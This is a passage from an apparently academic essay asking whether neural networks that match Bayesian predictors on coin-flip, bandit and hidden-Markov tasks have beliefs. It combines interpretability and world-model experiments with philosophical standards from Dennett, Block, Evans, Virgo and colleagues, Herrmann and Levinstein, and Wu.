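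Another experiment, relevant to the memorizing and generalizing predictors, trained networks on sequences from three main dice (90% of the data) and many rarer dice (the other 10%). On new dice, networks trained with enough rare dice used directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors of the main dice. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated all of the benefit of context on the main dice but only 12% of it on new dice. Removing the other directions eliminated 4% of the benefit on the main dice and 96% on new dice. So one network can keep the information for recognizing familiar tasks separate from the information for learning new ones.

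In another task, the transformer did not compress its history. Sequences of random digits contained the characters of a hidden string of balanced brackets. After seven brackets, there are 35 possible beginnings but only four possible numbers of unclosed brackets. If all complete strings are equally likely, a predictor needs only that number. But the network, whose loss was near the optimum, kept the whole beginning. The number of unclosed brackets explained only 16% to 42% of the variance in its activations, while the whole beginning explained about 97%.

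These differences are large, whereas the ones the injectivity theorem guarantees could be tiny. As in the bijection task, the full posterior also keeps more information than prediction requires, because each hidden string includes the brackets already seen.

### Beliefs about processes met in a prompt

These networks were small and trained on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters, each from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The models first had to work out what the process was, and their predictions kept improving over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

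Linear maps recovered the beliefs from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. The activations carried information beyond next-letter probabilities where theory implies that beliefs do, but not for Mess3, where beliefs and next-letter probabilities are equivalent. Replacing the relevant part of the activation with the part for the correct belief left predictions about as good, while using the part for an unrelated belief made them much worse. Like the task-vector study, this study tests internal states and, by intervening on them, outputs.

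For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better. A map from activations to beliefs for one process recovered beliefs for related processes better than the true relation between those beliefs would allow, so some of what these maps recover is not specific to the process in the prompt.

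### Defining states by what can follow

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compare the continuations a model allows after different histories, so they need no map between internal states. They use the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory, by which two histories lead to the same state of a minimal machine exactly when the same continuations can follow both. Their *compression* test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same true state. Their *distinction* test checks whether, for two histories that lead to different states, the model correctly identifies the continuations that can follow one but not the other.

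Their main example is taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and then a list of turns, and the true state is the current intersection and the destination. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Distinction precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and distinction recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

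| Model | Legal next turn | Intersection found by a linear map | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Trained on shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Trained on random routes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

In the model trained on random routes, a linear map finds the current intersection 99% of the time. But for half the pairs of routes that end in the same place, the model makes different predictions about where a taxi can go next. So decoding a state from activations doesn't show that the network makes the same predictions whichever route led to that state. These failures also affect navigation. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips, but only 6% when the experimenters replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability.

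An injective transformer can still pass these tests, because they require equal continuations, not equal activations. Its activations after heads-tails and tails-heads can differ. The program that looks up lists of flips in a table can pass for the same reason. The tests treat a state as a set of histories with the same future. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-token predictions passes automatically. The tests are therefore useful for models whose predictions are only nearly perfect, since such a model can score well on average and still make errors that appear only several tokens later.

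In their original form, the tests don't apply to coin flips, because both heads and tails are always possible, so an experimenter would have to compare probabilities instead. The order effects that Chlon and colleagues measured in language models are failures of compression in this sense. Mohammadpour and Franke, who found a belief direction that carried over to withheld cases, also report successful compression. Once their networks had seen the parent, one child's value hardly affected the predictions for the other.

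Later work has extended the approach. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) has language models write out a chess position after a series of moves, then compares the move sequences possible from that position with those possible from the true one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrain a model on small sets of examples in which all histories with the same state have the same label, then check whether it labels other histories according to their state. Models of the board game Othello tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. Retraining tests which distinctions guide a model's further learning, which its predictions with fixed weights can't reveal.

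### Training a transition rule

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to make transformers behave more like state machines. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so it doesn't have to summarize its history. They added a small network that predicts the next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token, and they trained the transformer to make its activations predictable in this way.

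They prove that if these predictions and the next-token predictions are both exact, the activation is a "belief state", which they define as a sufficient statistic. But the last activation of almost any transformer already meets that definition because, by the injectivity theorem, it determines the whole prompt. The gain is that a small network can now update the activation without access to the earlier tokens.

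On random taxi routes, the extra training raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71. The share of trips completed despite frequent detours rose from 85% to 95%, and the effective number of dimensions in the activations fell to about a third. The standard model's 0.65 is higher than the 0.50 in the original study, perhaps because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one.

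They also tested the transition rule directly in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Starting from one activation, the small network repeatedly predicted the next activation, and the model drafted a token from each prediction. Although training had covered only two steps ahead, the full transformer accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens in a row on Wikipedia text. This tests both transitions and outputs, and the rule works for several steps. But a compression score of 0.71 means the taxi model still treats many equivalent histories differently.

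## Which kind of equivalence supports saying that the system has beliefs?

After heads, tails, heads, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior gives a probability of 11/16 to the hypothesis that the coin favors heads. If a trained network makes the same predictions, or has states that map onto that agent's states, it is still an open question whether the network believes anything about the coin. Philosophers have proposed several standards for belief, mostly with people, brains or language models in mind, but the coin and bandit agents are simple enough to show exactly what counts as a belief under each standard.

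### Belief as whatever predicts behavior

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a strategy people use to predict one another, which he calls the *intentional stance*. An observer works out what a rational agent in the system's position ought to believe and want, then predicts that the system will do whatever serves those wants if the beliefs are true. For Dennett, any system whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

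Feder and Urbanke in effect took this stance toward a transformer when they predicted its losses on scrambled labels from those of a Bayes-optimal predictor. Their predictions were close. For plain coin flips, the stance adds less, because Laplace's formula (h+1)/(n+2) already predicts the network's behavior without referring to beliefs. Dennett accepts such cases. He puts a thermostat at the bottom of his scale, since an observer can describe it as believing that the room is cold but gains very little by doing so.

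Decision theorists have a more formal version. A *representation theorem*, like the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, shows that if an agent's preferences among options meet certain conditions (for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), there is exactly one probability function that, with a suitable measure of value or *utility*, makes the agent a maximizer of expected utility. On this view, the agent's degrees of belief are those probabilities.

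A bandit agent reveals far too few preferences for a representation theorem to determine its beliefs. In the three-pull bandit, an agent with a single internal state can be exactly Bayes-optimal. If it pulls arm A again after two payouts from A, that choice fits the posterior Beta(3,1) and any other posterior that favors A. So even someone who identifies beliefs with the best representation of choices has no reason to attribute Beta(3,1) to the agent rather than one of the others.

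Richer preferences also don't establish that an agent has Bayesian beliefs. Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences which fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In his example, b = 9p + 1 replaces each probability p, so degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. After heads, tails, heads, the coin agent believes in heads to degree 6.4 and in tails to degree 4.6. If it weights payoffs by b − 1 instead of p, it ranks all bets exactly as before.

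A realist about belief can answer that this is only a change of scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks when such alternatives are different psychological models and when they are notational variants. Zynda's example looks like a notational variant, at least for these agents. Each value of p corresponds to one value of b, every update of one has a counterpart in the other, and two-way simulation would count them as equivalent. This answer doesn't work for the priors that behavior in a short episode leaves undetermined, because an agent that considers only two coins possible has different hypotheses, in any notation, from one that considers every bias possible.

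Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, object to any definition of belief in terms of preference. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about what will happen but is indifferent among all outcomes. No choice could reveal the monk's degrees of belief, yet he has them, so they suggest treating degree of belief as a basic concept. Like the monk, the coin network has no preference between heads and tails. It outputs a probability, but we still need an argument that this number expresses a belief.

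Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that being able to represent an agent as having certain beliefs doesn't mean the agent has them. An observer can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while leaving his preferences unchanged. Because a representation theorem assigns beliefs on the basis of preferences, it would still assign Holmes his old beliefs, which he no longer has.

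Meacham and Weisberg argue that both ways of supplying the missing link fail. If the link is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer, which is hard to reconcile with maximizing expected utility. If the link is a definition, nothing connects the defined quantity to what people ordinarily mean by belief. The advice to maximize expected utility also becomes empty, because anyone with "beliefs" in the defined sense already does so.

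The empirical half of this argument is weaker against trained networks, which often come much closer to the Bayesian ideal than people do. The other half applies in full. If an experimenter defines a network's belief as the posterior recovered from its simulated continuations, then saying that the network has this belief adds nothing to a description of its predictions.

Dennett's best reply is that the comparison with a teller fails as soon as a customer asks for anything unusual. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description more compact than a list of every detail, and that an observer who ignores it misses something. Two counts and a short formula compactly describe a network with a huge number of possible histories, but they describe a lookup table with the same outputs just as compactly.

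### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits within a fixed time. Whenever the human types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

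Such a machine could be built for the coin game, so the common reply that its list would be impossibly long doesn't apply here. A program that looks up the Bayesian prediction for every history of up to 19 flips needs 1,048,575 entries, or about 4 megabytes at four bytes each. It is Bayes-optimal for a 20-flip episode, but it doesn't seem to believe anything about the coin. Its entries for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are separate, and they agree only because whoever filled in the table calculated both.

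Block credits his machine's intelligence to its programmers. Someone might similarly credit a trained network's answers to its training, so the origin of the answers can't be the whole difference between the network and the table. How the system gets from a new history to an answer seems more important. For episodes of 100 flips, the table would need about 10^30 entries. A small network that predicts well on such episodes can't store them all, so it must use some of its machinery for many histories, but we can't tell from its size what it reuses.

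Neither kind of simulation separates these cases well. If we require only a map from the system's states to the counts, the table qualifies as having beliefs. Also requiring a map back, and therefore minimal states, excludes the table, but it also excludes the statistician who keeps a notebook of the flips and, by the injectivity theorem, almost every transformer.

A network might count as having beliefs if it nearly merges equivalent histories, but this criterion depends on how an experimenter measures closeness. A transformer's activations after heads-tails and tails-heads could differ by an amount too small to matter, while a lookup table's entries for the two histories would remain wholly separate.

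Suppose a version of the table program stores the two counts and adds to one of them a fraction below 0.001 that encodes the whole list of flips. The states after heads-tails and tails-heads are then less than 0.001 apart, while each new flip moves the state by about 1. The program merges equivalent histories almost perfectly if we measure the distance between states, but it may find its answers by looking up the fraction in the table, without using the counts. An experimenter could instead call two states close if they lead to nearly the same later predictions, but then even the ordinary table merges equivalent histories perfectly.

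Near-merging can also fail in a network that predicts very well. The network in the hidden-brackets experiment remembered far more than it needed, but that is no reason to deny that it had beliefs. So requiring near-merging avoids the theorem about transformers but has the same flaw as requiring minimal states. A better standard would depend on which part of a state produces the answers.

### One state behind many answers

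Gareth Evans (1981) proposed such a standard for knowledge of language in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*. He considers a language whose ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. One theory of the language has a separate axiom for the meaning of each sentence. Another has an axiom for each name and each predicate, and a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the sentences, so a speaker's understanding of the sentences fits both.

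Evans thought there could still be a fact about which theory the speaker tacitly knows. If it is the theory with separate names and predicates, a single state of the speaker helps explain how they understand all ten sentences that contain a given name. Evidence for this can come from how people learn and forget. A speaker who has met a name and a predicate in different sentences should understand the new sentence that combines them, and damage to one state should affect all ten sentences together. In *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory*, Martin Davies (1987) developed this into a general requirement that the speaker's causal structure mirror the structure of derivations in the theory.

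The coin programs differ in this way. Heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all put the counting program in the same state, two heads and one tail, which explains why the prediction is 3/5 each time. A fault in how the program handles that state would spoil all three predictions, whereas erasing the table's entry for heads-tails-heads would leave the other two intact. Changing the prior from Beta(1,1) to Beta(1,5) means changing one constant in the counting program's formula, from (h+1)/(n+2) to (h+1)/(n+6), but it means rewriting every entry in the table.

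This standard allows a transformer to remember the order of the flips, as long as a common internal factor explains why different orders lead to the same prediction. It therefore excludes the table but not the statistician who keeps a notebook. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks extended an inference to a combination withheld from training, which is very similar to Evans's evidence from learning. By contrast, Daniels and colleagues' network could use a label for one prediction but not for the next, which suggests separate mechanisms where a single belief should have served both. Tests that alter a decoded belief can add to this evidence if they change only the decoded part, since replacing the whole list of flips would also change the table's answer correctly.

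Transformers are a harder case, because each final activation affects only one prediction, whereas a recurrent network's memory contributes to all the later ones. Evans's requirement concerns what different abilities have in common, so a state doesn't strictly have to last to meet it. Still, people ordinarily think of a belief as something that persists between uses, and the transformer's activation doesn't persist.

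The standard also needs a theory for the network to mirror, and Bayes' rule can be derived in more than one way. An experimenter who finds a state that works like a count has confirmed that the network mirrors the counting version. Whether the network therefore mirrors "Bayesian inference" depends on whether the different versions are treated as one theory or several.

Evans denied that tacit knowledge of this kind is belief. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food can use what it learned only to avoid that food. A man who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or eat a little of it to get out of an obligation, depending on what he wants. The coin network uses its state only to predict the next flip. A bandit agent uses its state for both exploration and exploitation, but always for the same reward. Even if such agents meet the causal requirement, Evans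 would have said that their states are not beliefs until they can serve new goals. The transfer test checks for something similar by changing the payoffs.

### Any consistent interpretation

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask for less. They take a machine with states, inputs and a rule for updating the state, and look for an *interpretation* of it. This consists of a model, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis, and a map that assigns a distribution over the hypotheses to every state. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input can take the machine from one state to another,

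belief in h before × probability of the input under h = predicted probability of the input × belief in h after,

for every hypothesis h. This is Bayes' rule without the division. For the counting program after two heads and one tail, the belief is 12θ²(1−θ). One more head should satisfy

12θ²(1−θ) × θ = 3/5 × 20θ³(1−θ),

and it does, because 20θ³(1−θ) is the density of Beta(4,2), the distribution assigned to the next state.

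The definition depends only on the machine's internal dynamics, so the hypotheses may be badly wrong about the world. Virgo and colleagues intend this, since someone can reason consistently from false assumptions. An agent that considers only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins possible has consistent beliefs even when it is watching a fair coin.

But a machine can have several consistent interpretations. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that tracks only how many more heads than tails have occurred, which they interpret as deciding between coins with biases of 0.25 and 0.75. A machine that counts heads and tails separately can be interpreted the same way, because its counts determine the difference. It therefore has one interpretation in which it considers every bias possible and another in which it considers only two. After two heads and one tail, its predicted chance of heads is 0.6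 under the first and 0.625 under the second.

If the machine also outputs predictions, an experimenter could require them to agree with the interpretation. That would rule out one of the two interpretations here, although a short episode would still allow more than one prior. But the definition doesn't involve outputs, so it is very permissive. The counting machine's interpretation also applies to the list program, because the program's lists determine the counts. It applies to a tape recorder that stores the flips and never predicts anything and, by the injectivity theorem, to almost any transformer with random weights, at least for the states it can reach.

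The definition is also too strict in one respect. Virgo and colleagues show that a finite machine in which any input could lead from any state to any other has only trivial interpretations, in which every state has the same meaning. This holds however improbable the transitions are. Suppose the counting program for 20-flip episodes had a one-in-a-billion chance, after each flip, of jumping to a randomly chosen state. It would lose every non-trivial interpretation, although its behavior would hardly change. A theory of trained networks would need similar equations for approximate inference, which Virgo and colleagues suggest developing.

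The proposal by Virgo and colleagues is demanding because its consistency equation must hold for every possible input, not only for those that occurred. Hilary Putnam's argument that any physical system implements any computation, if we can choose the map between them freely, therefore has little force against it. Virgo and colleagues also accept that the choice of interpretation is partly up to the observer, and they compare their approach with Dennett's. They leave open whether wider context, such as a designer's intention or natural selection, could single out one interpretation. For a meta-learned agent, the obvious context is the training distribution. But the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found means that a network's implicit prior can differ from its set of training tasks, so training wouldn't always single out the right interpretation.

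### Standards for language models

A language model trained to predict text might represent which sentences are true because doing so helps it predict. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in response to the many skeptics who argue that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. They think this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution favored reproduction, not truth, but people still track the truth in many areas because it helps. The result of Ortega and colleagues is a precise parallel, since training for log loss rewards whatever helps a network match the posterior predictive.

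Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can elicit a person's degree of belief by paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the payment, and there is no reason to think that it would want the money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside the model. They usually train a *probe*, a separate small model that tries to tell from the internal state whether a sentence is true. What the probe finds counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements:

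- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** They should roughly obey logic and probability, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
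- **Use.** The model should use the representation in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows why they don't rely on accuracy alone. One group's probes had classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth on the original sentences but not on the negated ones. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a model that tracked what most Westerners believe could satisfy many of the same logical relations as one that tracked the truth.

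Accuracy isn't quite the right requirement for the small agents. Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 lands tails twice. An agent that considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 should then give odds of 16 to 1 in favor of 0.2, the wrong bias. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided against it because it is hard to say what a model should conclude from most of the internet. They allow that reasonableness could be the better standard for models trained on specially made data. In the coin game, an experimenter can test reasonableness directly against the exact posterior.

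The other requirements are harder to apply. A coin network's probabilities for heads and tails add up to 1 because of how its output layer works, so their sum isn't evidence of coherence. Giving the same answer after heads-tails and tails-heads is a better test, and many language models fail it. Uniformity means little for a network with only one kind of task. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks come closest to meeting all four requirements, since the same internal direction worked in all three contexts and affected more than one prediction, though those contexts differ much less than geography and arithmetic do.

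As Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement concerns beliefs at one time and leaves their stability over time to later work. So their list of requirements omits changing predictions correctly as evidence arrives, which is what the meta-learned agents do best. A standard for both kinds of system would also need to cover updating.

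A lookup table could meet much of this standard. A probe could decode accurate, coherent beliefs from its lists, and its answers depend on those lists. The standard would exclude the table only if "use" meant that the model reads the belief itself, not a larger record from which a probe can calculate the belief. On that definition, the fourth requirement comes close to Evans's.

### A useful description, or something less than belief?

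Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brains. In *Bayes in the Brain*, Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès (2012) considered the many experiments in which people perform perceptual tasks almost as well as a Bayesian observer. They concluded that Bayesian models were then tools for organizing and predicting what people do, and did not yet describe a mechanism. On the same view of networks, "the network believes the coin favors heads" would be a convenient summary of the network's predictions, with no claim about its internal states.

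They thought researchers could still learn that the brain is a Bayesian machine if Bayesian models also made secure and informative predictions about mechanisms. Research on small transformers has begun to make such predictions. Piotrowski and colleagues, for example, used a theory of belief updating to predict how attention would behave, and their measurements agreed. This makes a purely instrumental attitude hard to maintain for that network, although the results suggest that it approximates Bayes' rule rather than applying it in the usual step-by-step form.

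Wu accepts that a system can update a posterior correctly but argues that this isn't enough for belief. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden bit determines whether a system should leave an input bit as it is or reverse it, and a single labeled case reveals the hidden bit. Two systems then store the same correct posterior and report it when asked. The first uses the posterior to classify new inputs and is always right, while the second always leaves the input as it is and so is wrong whenever the input should be reversed.

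A language model came close to the second system in Balcells and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3.5-9B often predicted less well than the beliefs in its activations would have allowed. Finding a posterior inside a system therefore doesn't show how much of the system's behavior the posterior governs.

Using a state isn't sufficient for belief either, according to Wu, who follows David Hume in distinguishing belief from mere supposition. A scientist can calculate correctly from a theory she thinks is false. A language model continuing a story may likewise infer what the narrator expects without itself expecting it. The coin network has only one way of using its state, so it seems more accurate to say that the distinction between believing and supposing doesn't apply to it than to conclude that its state is a belief by default.

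We can also ask what the state is about. Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of hypotheses but doesn't determine what the hypotheses mean. The experimenter calls the hidden parameter the bias of a coin, but the network receives only zeros and ones. The same trained weights would work equally well for rainy and dry days if the chance of rain varied in the same way. Wu asks how a learner comes to have an idea of causation, and traces Hume's answer to a feeling of being carried from one event to the one that usually follows it. On this account, whether a language model has such a feeling is a separate, open question.

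A critic could fairly reply that this standard is stricter than most talk of belief requires. People ascribe beliefs to animals without settling what the animals feel, and other theories explain meaning by a state's role or its connections to the world. This reply doesn't refute the argument about supposition, which matters most for language models because they can take on many roles.

An agent can have a perfect posterior for a claim without believing the claim outright. Wu discusses a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which someone believes a claim if its probability stays above some threshold, at least 1/2, under every supposition compatible with everything else they believe. After heads, tails, heads, the probability that the coin favors heads is 11/16. But if the agent supposes that the next flip lands tails, which it has no good reason to rule out, the posterior becomes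 Beta(3,3) and the probability drops to exactly 1/2. On this account, even the ideal Bayesian agent has only a degree of belief at this point that the coin favors heads, and a network that matches it can't have more than that.

For degrees of belief, Evans and Davies's causal standard sorts the coin programs most sensibly, because it excludes the lookup table but allows a system to remember more than it needs. Evans's own restriction also seems right, because a state that can only produce the next forecast has one of the roles of a belief, and calling it a belief in the full sense would suggest abilities the agent lacks. Wu would not accept any of the following equivalences as sufficient.

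| Kind of equivalence | What it shows | What it leaves open | Positions that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs for the same inputs | The network predicts or chooses as the Bayesian agent does | Whether it computes its answers or looks them up, and sometimes which posterior fits | Dennett; the view that beliefs are whatever best represents choices |
| A map from the network's states to the Bayesian agent's | The network's states retain the information in the posterior | Whether the network or the map does the counting | Virgo and colleagues, who don't require the outputs to match |
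| Maps in both directions | The network also keeps nothing that the Bayesian agent discards | How it carries out each update, and why extra memory should rule out belief | None |
| Nearly equal states after equivalent histories | Most of the variation in the states reflects the posterior | Which part of the state produces the answers | None |
| One internal state behind answers that share a derivation | The network reuses the same information where the theory does | Whether the state can serve new goals, and what it is about | Evans and Davies, for tacit knowledge; Herrmann and Levinstein, if their other requirements also hold |
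| The same steps within each update | The network follows a particular Bayesian algorithm | Which algorithm should count as the Bayesian agent's | None requires it; Colombo and Seriès would treat it as evidence of a Bayesian mechanism |
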